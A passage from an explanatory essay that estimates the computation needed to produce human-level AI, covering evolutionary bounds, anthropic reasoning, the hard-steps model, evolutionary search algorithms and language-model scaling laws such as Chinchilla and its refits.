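MacKay's model gives a better idea of how much computation could be saved, at least for a lock that clicks at each correct digit. In the model, a population of a million is large enough that a wrong digit rarely spreads to everyone by chance, and adding more individuals would barely speed up the search. Nature had around 10²¹ nematodes alive at once. If an engineer tested two million children per generation for 200,000 generations, and each test ran a human-sized brain for thirty years (10²⁴ FLOP), the search would take 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP, about 250,000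 times less than evolution's total. A less smooth path would take more computation, and shorter tests or smaller brains would take less.

Shulman and Bostrom admit that they have no good way to estimate the saving and that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The last figure is far below the training compute of GPT-1, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is believable only for the much higher totals from detailed neuron models. Reducing 10⁴¹ FLOP to the 10²⁷ FLOP of today's largest training runs would take a saving of 14 orders of magnitude. That is well inside their range, but nothing in the evolutionary record supports that particular figure.

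### Whether Earth was lucky

The total could also be too low. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets with animals. Simulating a single planet with animals, using 10⁴¹ FLOP, would almost certainly not produce it. Yet the inhabitants of a planet where it did evolve would see that evolution had succeeded there, as people on Earth do.

This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed. Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably find themselves on a planet without it, so its existence on Earth is evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. But intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet however hard it was.

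Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and the two main approaches give very different answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers in some *reference class*, such as all intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which people usually combine with SSA, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

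Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you were certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. SIA first makes tails a hundred times likelier, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number then favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

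SIA strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there are more observers if it evolves on more planets. Shulman and Bostrom consider a hypothesis on which only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. A believer in SIA would almost rule it out, even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times likelier than its rival. But if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on an old planet with no sign of aliens, so the best fit is a process that takes billions of years and succeeds fairly often.

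That is a lot to conclude from the fact that we exist. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain that they live in one. Many people consider this a good reason to reject SIA, and must then look at the biological evidence.

### Octopuses and crows

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the best evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other lineages.

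The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a worm's nervous system to this level of intelligence therefore can't have required extraordinary luck, unless the luck came from something the animals share.

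The worm from which octopuses and humans both descend may have had some unusual feature that made its nervous system easy to extend. Eyes, similarly, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins, which were already present in a common ancestor. An octopus's intelligence may also depend on methods that, like a chess program's, don't scale up to human intelligence. There is no second example of human-level intelligence, though modern humans may be partly responsible for that, since they took over the niche and may have helped drive other human species to extinction.

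### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution is another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets become uninhabitable before it appears. He reasoned that the typical time has no obvious connection with a star's lifetime, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

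In Carter's model, evolution has to pass through several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The probability of completing *n* such steps within time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour. Among the few people who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left over at the end.

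This leftover time limits the number of steps. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so in the first four fifths of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ for n steps, which is 21 percent for seven steps and 1 percent for twenty. Shulman infers that there were probably no more than seven, and no more than one since the first primates. If a few steps required most of the luck, ordinary evolution was enough for everything between them.

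Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and humans. They seem to have happened once each, and to be evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years. But an event that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily unlikely.

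Other lineages may have done the same thing and left no trace. Plants and many algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancient cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar within the last 140 million years, though biologists long thought it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have noticed. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, by taking over the niche or by changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air and so destroyed the conditions in which life began.

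Oxygen could also explain why humans appeared so late. People need at least half the present oxygen level to live permanently, and open fires need nearly 90 percent of it. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history so far had passed. If the window for humans opened then and will close in 1.1 billion years, humans appeared about a quarter of the way through it, which is not suspiciously late. This timing also suggests that few, if any, hard steps fell within the window, because with three of them only about 2 percent of successful planets would be this early.

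Mills and colleagues weaken Carter's original reason for proposing hard steps, which was that the late arrival of intelligence suggests it was unlikely to evolve. They don't claim to have disproved his model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen itself to have been likely, and they acknowledge that this is unknown.

### How much weight the bound can bear

Most of this possible luck doesn't affect how much computation an engineer would need to build intelligence. If the origin of life, the origin of complex cells or the rise of oxygen was a fluke, intelligent aliens are rare, but computers don't need cells or oxygen. Only luck in the evolution of nervous systems can make 10⁴¹ FLOP too low as an upper bound.

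How much too low evolution's total could be depends on the number of hard steps as well as on the odds. If animals had only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of evolving human-level intelligence in the time they had, simulating 10²⁰ planets from scratch would take 10⁶¹ FLOP. But a simulated planet never becomes uninhabitable, so an engineer could run one for longer instead. The probability of success grows as *t*ⁿ, where *t* is the running time and *n* is the number of hard steps. Five hard steps would therefore require a run about 10⁴ times as long, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Two would require 10⁵¹ FLOP, and one would require the full 10⁶¹. The timing evidence suggests that there were few hard steps among animals, but this is reassuring only if there were none, because a single very improbable step would require the most computation.

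Under SIA, such a step is very unlikely and 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable ceiling, give or take a few orders of magnitude. The account by Mills and colleagues supports much the same conclusion without SIA, if human-level intelligence was also likely to evolve once there was enough oxygen. Under SSA with Carter's model, the ceiling is much less secure. Octopuses and crows are evidence against a hard step between worms and clever animals, but there could still be one between clever animals and humans, or in the evolution of the first nervous systems.

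We couldn't necessarily tell from the timing of evolution whether Earth's nervous systems were a lucky design. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, but the first kind to appear takes over and usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. The few planets that got a kind that could would have an ordinary-looking history. An engineer could partly get around this by studying existing nervous systems and copying whatever makes them easy to extend. A hard step between chimpanzees and humans would be harder to get around, since there would be no intermediate animal to copy and perhaps little warning before a machine made the same jump.

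The bound is therefore fairly good evidence that a finite, though enormous, amount of search is enough to produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence of how much an engineer would need.

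## What evolutionary search costs on computers

Computer scientists have run artificial evolution since the 1960s. They have applied it to problems far smaller than evolving a brain, but their work shows what determines how much computation such a search requires.

An evolutionary algorithm repeats three steps. It varies existing candidates to make new ones, evaluates each new candidate, and selects the parents of the next round. A candidate can be a list of numbers, a neural network or a program, as long as a computer can alter it and score the result. The total cost is:

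search compute = rounds × candidates per round × (FLOP to propose a candidate + FLOP to evaluate it)

Proposing random changes takes almost no computation, so a traditional evolutionary algorithm uses nearly all of its computation to evaluate fitness. The earlier figure of 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP for evolving a human-sized brain along a smooth path comes from this formula. Different machines can evaluate candidates from the same round at the same time, but the rounds must run one after another.

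### Why gradients are cheaper

*Backpropagation*, the usual name for the backward pass through a model's layers, computes the whole gradient and only triples the computation needed for an evaluation, however many parameters the model has. An evolutionary algorithm has only the scores to guide its search.

*Evolution strategies* are evolutionary algorithms that estimate the gradient from scores. The algorithm makes *N* copies of the model and adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy. It scores the copies and then shifts the original model towards the noise that scored well:

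estimated gradient = average over the copies of (change in score ÷ σ) × **v**

Here **v** is a list of *d* random numbers, one for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the noise. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that with unlimited copies this average approaches the true gradient as *d* grows, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*.

With a limited number of copies, most of the estimate is noise. If the score changes in proportion to small changes in the parameters, one copy reveals the slope along only one random direction out of *d*. It still pushes the model along the whole of **v**, nearly all of which is unrelated to the gradient. Working out the average error gives:

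(size of the error)² ÷ (size of the gradient)² = (*d* + 1) ÷ *N*

The error is at least as large as the gradient until *N* is about *d*. An engineer can use fewer copies and take smaller steps to limit the noise, but the model then needs proportionally more steps, so the total number of evaluations stays about the same.

For a model with a billion parameters, backpropagation takes 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. Running a billion noisy copies takes 2 × 10⁹ FLOP each, or 2 × 10¹⁸ in total, about 330 million times as much. This ratio grows with the size of the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it would be 58 billion, which would raise the training compute from 3 × 10²³ to about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is far less than Cotra's 10⁴¹, but about twenty million times the largest training run so far.

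The penalty is much smaller when the score depends on only *k* combinations of the parameters. Noise in every other direction then leaves the score unchanged, so *k* replaces *d* in the formula. A model with a billion parameters and a *k* of 100 would need only a few hundred copies per step.

Unlike backpropagation, evolution strategies don't need to calculate the slope of the score, so they also work when the score is, for example, a program's running time or the result of a laboratory test. They use less memory because the computer doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass.

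### Which targets selection can reach

Some targets are out of reach for selection at any realistic population size. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, gives a mathematical theory of which ones. An organism meets situations described by *n* yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of *n* proteins is present, and for each situation *x* there is a best response *f*(*x*), either +1 or −1. A variant *r* has its own responses, and its fitness is:

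performance of *r* = average of *f*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) over the situations that occur

A perfect variant scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Valiant calls a class of targets *evolvable* if mutation and selection can get close to any target in it, from any starting point, with limited resources. The numbers of generations, variants and experiences may grow like *n*² or *n*³, but not like 2ⁿ.

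The rule "respond only if conditions 1 and 4 both hold" is evolvable, at least when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps a condition. With *n* conditions to choose from, there are about *n*² possible mutations at each step, few enough for a population to try them all.

Under a *parity* rule, by contrast, the organism should respond if an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset hold. A variant whose subset is wrong by even one condition gives the best response exactly half the time and scores 0. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and selection has nothing to favor until a variant has the right one. Selection fails because it uses only one total from a lifetime of experience. A learner that can look at individual situations can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset after little more than a hundred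 of them.

Vitaly Feldman later proved that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning. The learner may propose any function and receive an estimate of how well it correlates with the target, but never sees an example. If the frequencies of the situations are fixed in advance, selection can still evolve every class of functions known to be learnable from statistics about the examples, as Feldman and Valiant explain in *The Learning Power of Evolution*. A mechanism that must work for all possible frequencies can do much less. Kanade notes in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (2011) that such a mechanism can't even be guaranteed to beat chance on linear separators, the kind of rule that a single artificial neuron computes. Natural selection didn't have to meet this requirement, because it only had to succeed in the environments that occurred.

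A second line of theory studies *fitness landscapes*, in which each genome has a height equal to its fitness and its neighbours differ from it by one mutation. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the effects of mutations add up, as in MacKay's model, there is one peak and every step towards it goes uphill. When the effects interact, there can also be lower peaks, called local optima, that trap a population. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that a population may also fail to reach any peak in a feasible time. Even when every step is an improvement, the path may wind so much that its length grows exponentially with the number of genes. If every two extra genes double the path's length, 120 genes give about 10¹⁸ steps, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

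In some of these landscapes, always taking the best available mutation leads to an exponentially long climb, even though a short uphill path exists (*Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four*, 2024). In others, every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long (*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, 2026). Even there, an engineer could find the highest peak efficiently with a method unavailable to natural selection, one that uses knowledge of which genes interact and doesn't have to move one mutation at a time.

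Mathematicians built these landscapes to be difficult, and nobody knows whether the landscape that led to human brains resembled them. But the problem extends beyond contrived examples. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) shows that on many landscapes the time to find a new biological function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence that has to adapt.

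### Searching for network designs and game players

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2017) describes one of the most compute-intensive searches of the 2010s. The search used one neural network to propose designs for another, an image classifier. It trained each design from scratch and scored it by accuracy, testing 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs over about four weeks. The proposals came from a trained network instead of random mutations, but the computation had the same structure as in an evolutionary search, with a full training run as each fitness evaluation. Esteban Real and colleagues soon used an evolutionary algorithm on a similar problem, which took about 20,000 designs and 3,150 GPU-days.

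Within about two years, other researchers had reduced the computation needed to a few GPU-days or less, with comparable accuracy. ENAS let candidate designs share trained parameters, so each one no longer needed its own training run. DARTS replaced the choice between designs with an adjustable blend of them, so the search could use gradient descent. The later searches also covered a narrower range of designs, so better search methods explain only part of the reduction.

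*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave evolution much less to start from. The candidates were learning algorithms made of basic mathematical operations, and the first ones were empty programs. Even for a trivial problem, an accurate algorithm could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates. The search was feasible only because the tests were so small that one processor core could run up to 10,000 of them per second. Without using gradients itself, the search rediscovered neural networks trained by backpropagation.

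Evolution strategies come much closer to matching reinforcement learning than they do to matching ordinary backpropagation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and makes the ones that earn rewards more likely, so it also has to estimate its gradient from random trials. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) compared the two methods on Atari video games. Evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much game play, but only about a third as much computation for the same amount of play, because there was no backward pass. With about the same total computation, evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They were also easy to spread over many machines, and with 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes.

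### Evolving language models

These networks had at most a few million parameters, and for years researchers assumed that evolution strategies would be hopeless for language models with billions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on models that had already been through ordinary training, using only 30 noisy copies per step. The models were tested on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

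Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 31 percent to 67 percent, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55 percent. Across seven models, evolution strategies improved accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with about 21 for the best reinforcement learning method. In most cases, they matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many trial answers.

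For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula gives a squared error about 230 million times the squared gradient. The method could hardly have worked unless nearly all of that noise was harmless. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise may be harmless because trained language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters is enough to teach them a new task. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, most of the learning had already happened in the earlier training, which used gradients.

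Training a language model from scratch is a harder test. Sarkar and colleagues made it practical with a method called EGGROLL. Ordinary noise for a table of *m* × *n* parameters requires *m* × *n* random numbers for each copy. EGGROLL multiplies a random column by a random row, which requires only *m* + *n* random numbers, and lets all the copies share the main part of the computation. At large population sizes, this makes training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise.

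They then trained a small six-layer language model with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did much worse than the large ones. The best result was an error of 3.40 bits per character of text, compared with 3.58 for a model of similar size trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. But the largest population took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run. The difference in FLOP was probably even larger, because a small model that reads 16 sequences at a time, as in the backpropagation run, leaves much of a GPU idle. The two models also differed in design, and the backpropagation run used a basic form of gradient descent.

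The contrast between 30 copies and a million fits the theory, since an untrained model has far more left to learn. The method is still improving for adjusting trained models. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) describes a version that needs one evaluation for each random direction, where EGGROLL needs two. With the same running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

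### Letting a language model propose the changes

A random edit to a working program usually breaks it. If a fraction *p* of proposed edits are improvements, a search that needs *m* improvements, each building on the last, takes about *m* ÷ *p* trials. A language model trained on a lot of code can raise *p* by proposing better edits than random ones.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search to improve programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies the first program and the scoring code, and the system keeps a database of programs and their scores. It shows a language model several earlier programs, asks for a change to one of them, runs the changed program and adds the result to the database. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known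 since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so each test can use much more computation. FunSearch was limited to tests of about 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing for each candidate. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 330,000 hours, the same as 3,300 tests of 100 hours. AlphaEvolve also filters candidates with easy tests before running the full ones. Larger language models did not improve FunSearch's results, but AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models.

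In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested Sakana AI's open-source system of the same name on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The system beat AlphaEvolve's result after testing about 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. It rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them, and it makes more use of the language models that have produced improvements.

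This small count can understate the computation used, though, because the winning program runs its own gradient-based optimiser and random search, so each of the 150 evaluations can involve many trial arrangements of the circles. Later systems do even more work that isn't counted. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), language-model agents run their own experiments between the official evaluations. *ExpEvolve* (2026) compares systems at about 200 tested programs each, but its limit doesn't include the language-model calls that propose and judge ideas. Doing more work outside the real test can be worthwhile when the test itself takes a lot of computation. In *Janus* (2026), the language model writes programs that predict the test's outcome using little computation, and the system runs the real test only on selected candidates.

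The counts also depend on luck. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found its best-known mathematical result, so someone repeating the search should expect to need about 35 runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) finds that the ranking of three search strategies depends on the budget. On one task, the strategy that was worst with a single run was best with forty. Many published comparisons use one to three runs, so small differences between these systems don't mean much. But the drop from millions of proposals to thousands or hundreds is too large to attribute to luck.

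A proposal of 10,000 tokens from a language model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 3,000 of them take 6 × 10¹⁸. If each test ran for 100 hours on an H100, the tests would add around 4 × 10²³. The language model's knowledge also took computation to produce. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times as much as this whole search, and relied on text and code that people had spent decades writing. Once trained, a model can be used in any number of searches.

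This lets people search for a better algorithm with little computation once a capable model exists, but it doesn't show that evolution could have produced the first such model with little computation. Most of the computation that produced that model went into learning from data with gradients.

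## How much computation learning from data requires

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which gradient descent adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. No fixed amount of computation completes pretraining, because larger runs keep producing better models. Researchers can instead measure how much extra training compute it takes to improve the model by a given amount, and a formula for this relationship is called a *scaling law*.

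The usual measure of quality is the *loss*. At every point in a text, the model gives each possible next token a probability *p*. The loss is the average of −ln *p* for the tokens that actually came next. It would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 0 if that probability were always 1.

To fit a scaling law, researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and record the final loss of each. They then search for the constants that make the formula match these losses most closely, and use it to predict the loss of a model so large that they can train it only once.

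In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the first influential laws of this kind to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, so each doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, about 3.4 percent.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and tokens

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and described their losses with the formula:

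*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. These last two terms make up the *reducible loss*, because more compute can shrink them.

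Training compute is *C* = 6*ND*, so a fixed budget means that *D* = *C*/(6*N*). Substituting this into the formula leaves *N* as the only unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

At the best split, then, making the model 1 percent larger helps exactly as much as adding 1 percent more text. Solving for *N* and *D* shows how each should grow with the budget:

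*N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* ∝ *C*^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for *N* in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 0.73, which means using ten times as much compute for 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers had been building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

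Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better on almost every other test.

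Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why the earlier advice was wrong. They reproduced it, getting an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, then corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which matters most in small models, and counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Their warm-up phase, during which the model learns in small steps, was also far too long for small models, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the step size shrinks later in training, but fixing that only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the remaining settings to each model's size brought it to 0.50.

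These mistakes harmed the smallest models most, so they changed the slope of the curve. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the recommended model 155 times larger, compared with 32 times for an exponent of 0.50.

### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake when they fitted the formula. Their fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants, and the resulting formula implied that a model with Chinchilla's computing budget should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although their other two methods had given about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The new fit also gives about 20.

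| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Extra compute to halve the reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The last row follows from the exponents. Halving *A*/*N*^α takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving *B*/*D*^β takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow by a factor of:

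2^(1/α + 1/β)

With the refitted constants, that means 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or 49 times as much compute. The original constants give 88 times as much compute, mainly because they require 11.4 times as many tokens.

Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In the refit, its reducible loss is 0.157 and its total loss is 1.974. Multiplying the compute by 49 gives 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 used, and roughly halves the reducible loss, but lowers the total loss only to 1.896. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 15.0 percent. This small average gain can still matter, because most tokens are either easy or unpredictable for any reader, and the few others include those that take knowledge or reasoning to predict.

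These figures are for the methods and data of 2022. Both have since improved, so reaching any given loss now takes less compute.

### What newer practice has changed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), researchers varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice. Yet few developers follow it today, because it minimises only training compute. A model that will serve many users also needs inference compute, at about 2*N* FLOP per token:

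lifetime compute = 6*ND* + 2*N* × tokens processed in use

By the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, would match Chinchilla's loss if it were trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but processing each token in use would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore require less compute in total after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens in use, which a popular service can do quickly.

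According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), developers trained OLMo-7B on 17.5 times as many tokens as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as many. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models for longer. If a model will make many attempts at each question, using a smaller one saves computation on every attempt.

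Mixtures of experts need a different formula because their compute depends on the parameters active for each token, while their loss also depends on their total number of parameters. An early study suggested that their advantage fades as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that all the models in that study were trained on the same number of tokens, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Researchers now fit separate laws for these models, as in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). Numerical precision may also matter, since Chinchilla was trained mostly with 16-bit arithmetic and the formula's constants might be different with 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

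The formula itself has a flaw that matters more now that developers train small models on so much text. It adds the effects of *N* and *D* together, as if extra text helped a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that increasing both lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They add one exponent, *k*:

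*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

When they made predictions for models that were larger than any in the fit and trained on more text, the average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on their own runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on the other grid. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas' best numbers of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100. Chinchilla's figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore reasonable for models of about Chinchilla's size but unreliable for much larger ones.

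### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Careful researchers can accurately predict the loss of a large training run from much smaller runs. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes Delphi, an open set of models that the group trained to test scaling laws. Before the largest run, which took 10²³ FLOP, the group published a forecast of its loss based on runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. Scaling laws also work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists predicted the losses of five models of particle collisions to within 1 percent, though these models used up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit.

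Delphi's success depended on more than the standard formula. In *Meta Models* (2026), a plain Chinchilla fit to the same small runs missed the losses of the seven larger runs by 0.149 on average, compared with 0.018 for the group's own forecast.

Predicting the compute needed to reach a given loss is much harder, because the curve is nearly flat close to *E*. By the refitted formula, lowering Chinchilla's total loss by 1 percent would take about twice as much compute as its training did. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a 1 percent reduction would take about 28 times that model's compute. A 1 percent error in the predicted loss can therefore lead to an error of more than a factor of ten in the predicted compute.

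Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run. Nothing in the records alone favored the most optimistic curve over the most pessimistic, yet the two differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

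A good theory of why power laws appear could help researchers choose between such curves, but they don't agree on one. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question open, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says that the Chinchilla formula has no theoretical basis and fits worse than standard machine-learning methods.

The quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues is one possible explanation for why loss falls as a power law. It treats a language model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, learned roughly in order of how often they are useful. If the frequency with which the *n*th skill is useful falls as 1/*n*^(1+*s*), the loss remaining after the first *n* skills are learned falls as 1/*n*^*s*. If this explanation is right, the power law continues only as long as the rarer skills follow the same pattern, and researchers can't tell from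 small models whether they do.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Nobody wants a low loss for its own sake, so the next step is to relate compute to scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy *Q* directly to compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

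−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

If accuracy *Q* on a benchmark starts at 1 percent and −ln *Q* halves each time compute grows by a fixed factor, accuracy rises to 10, 32, 56, 75 and then 87 percent over the first five increases. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on 12 benchmarks, predicting the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the models used to fit it. The average error was 2 percentage points, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so the formula works best on benchmarks where models have already begun to succeed.

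A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes in a rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that:

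score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. The fitted values are those that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit used no compute data, but the resulting capabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

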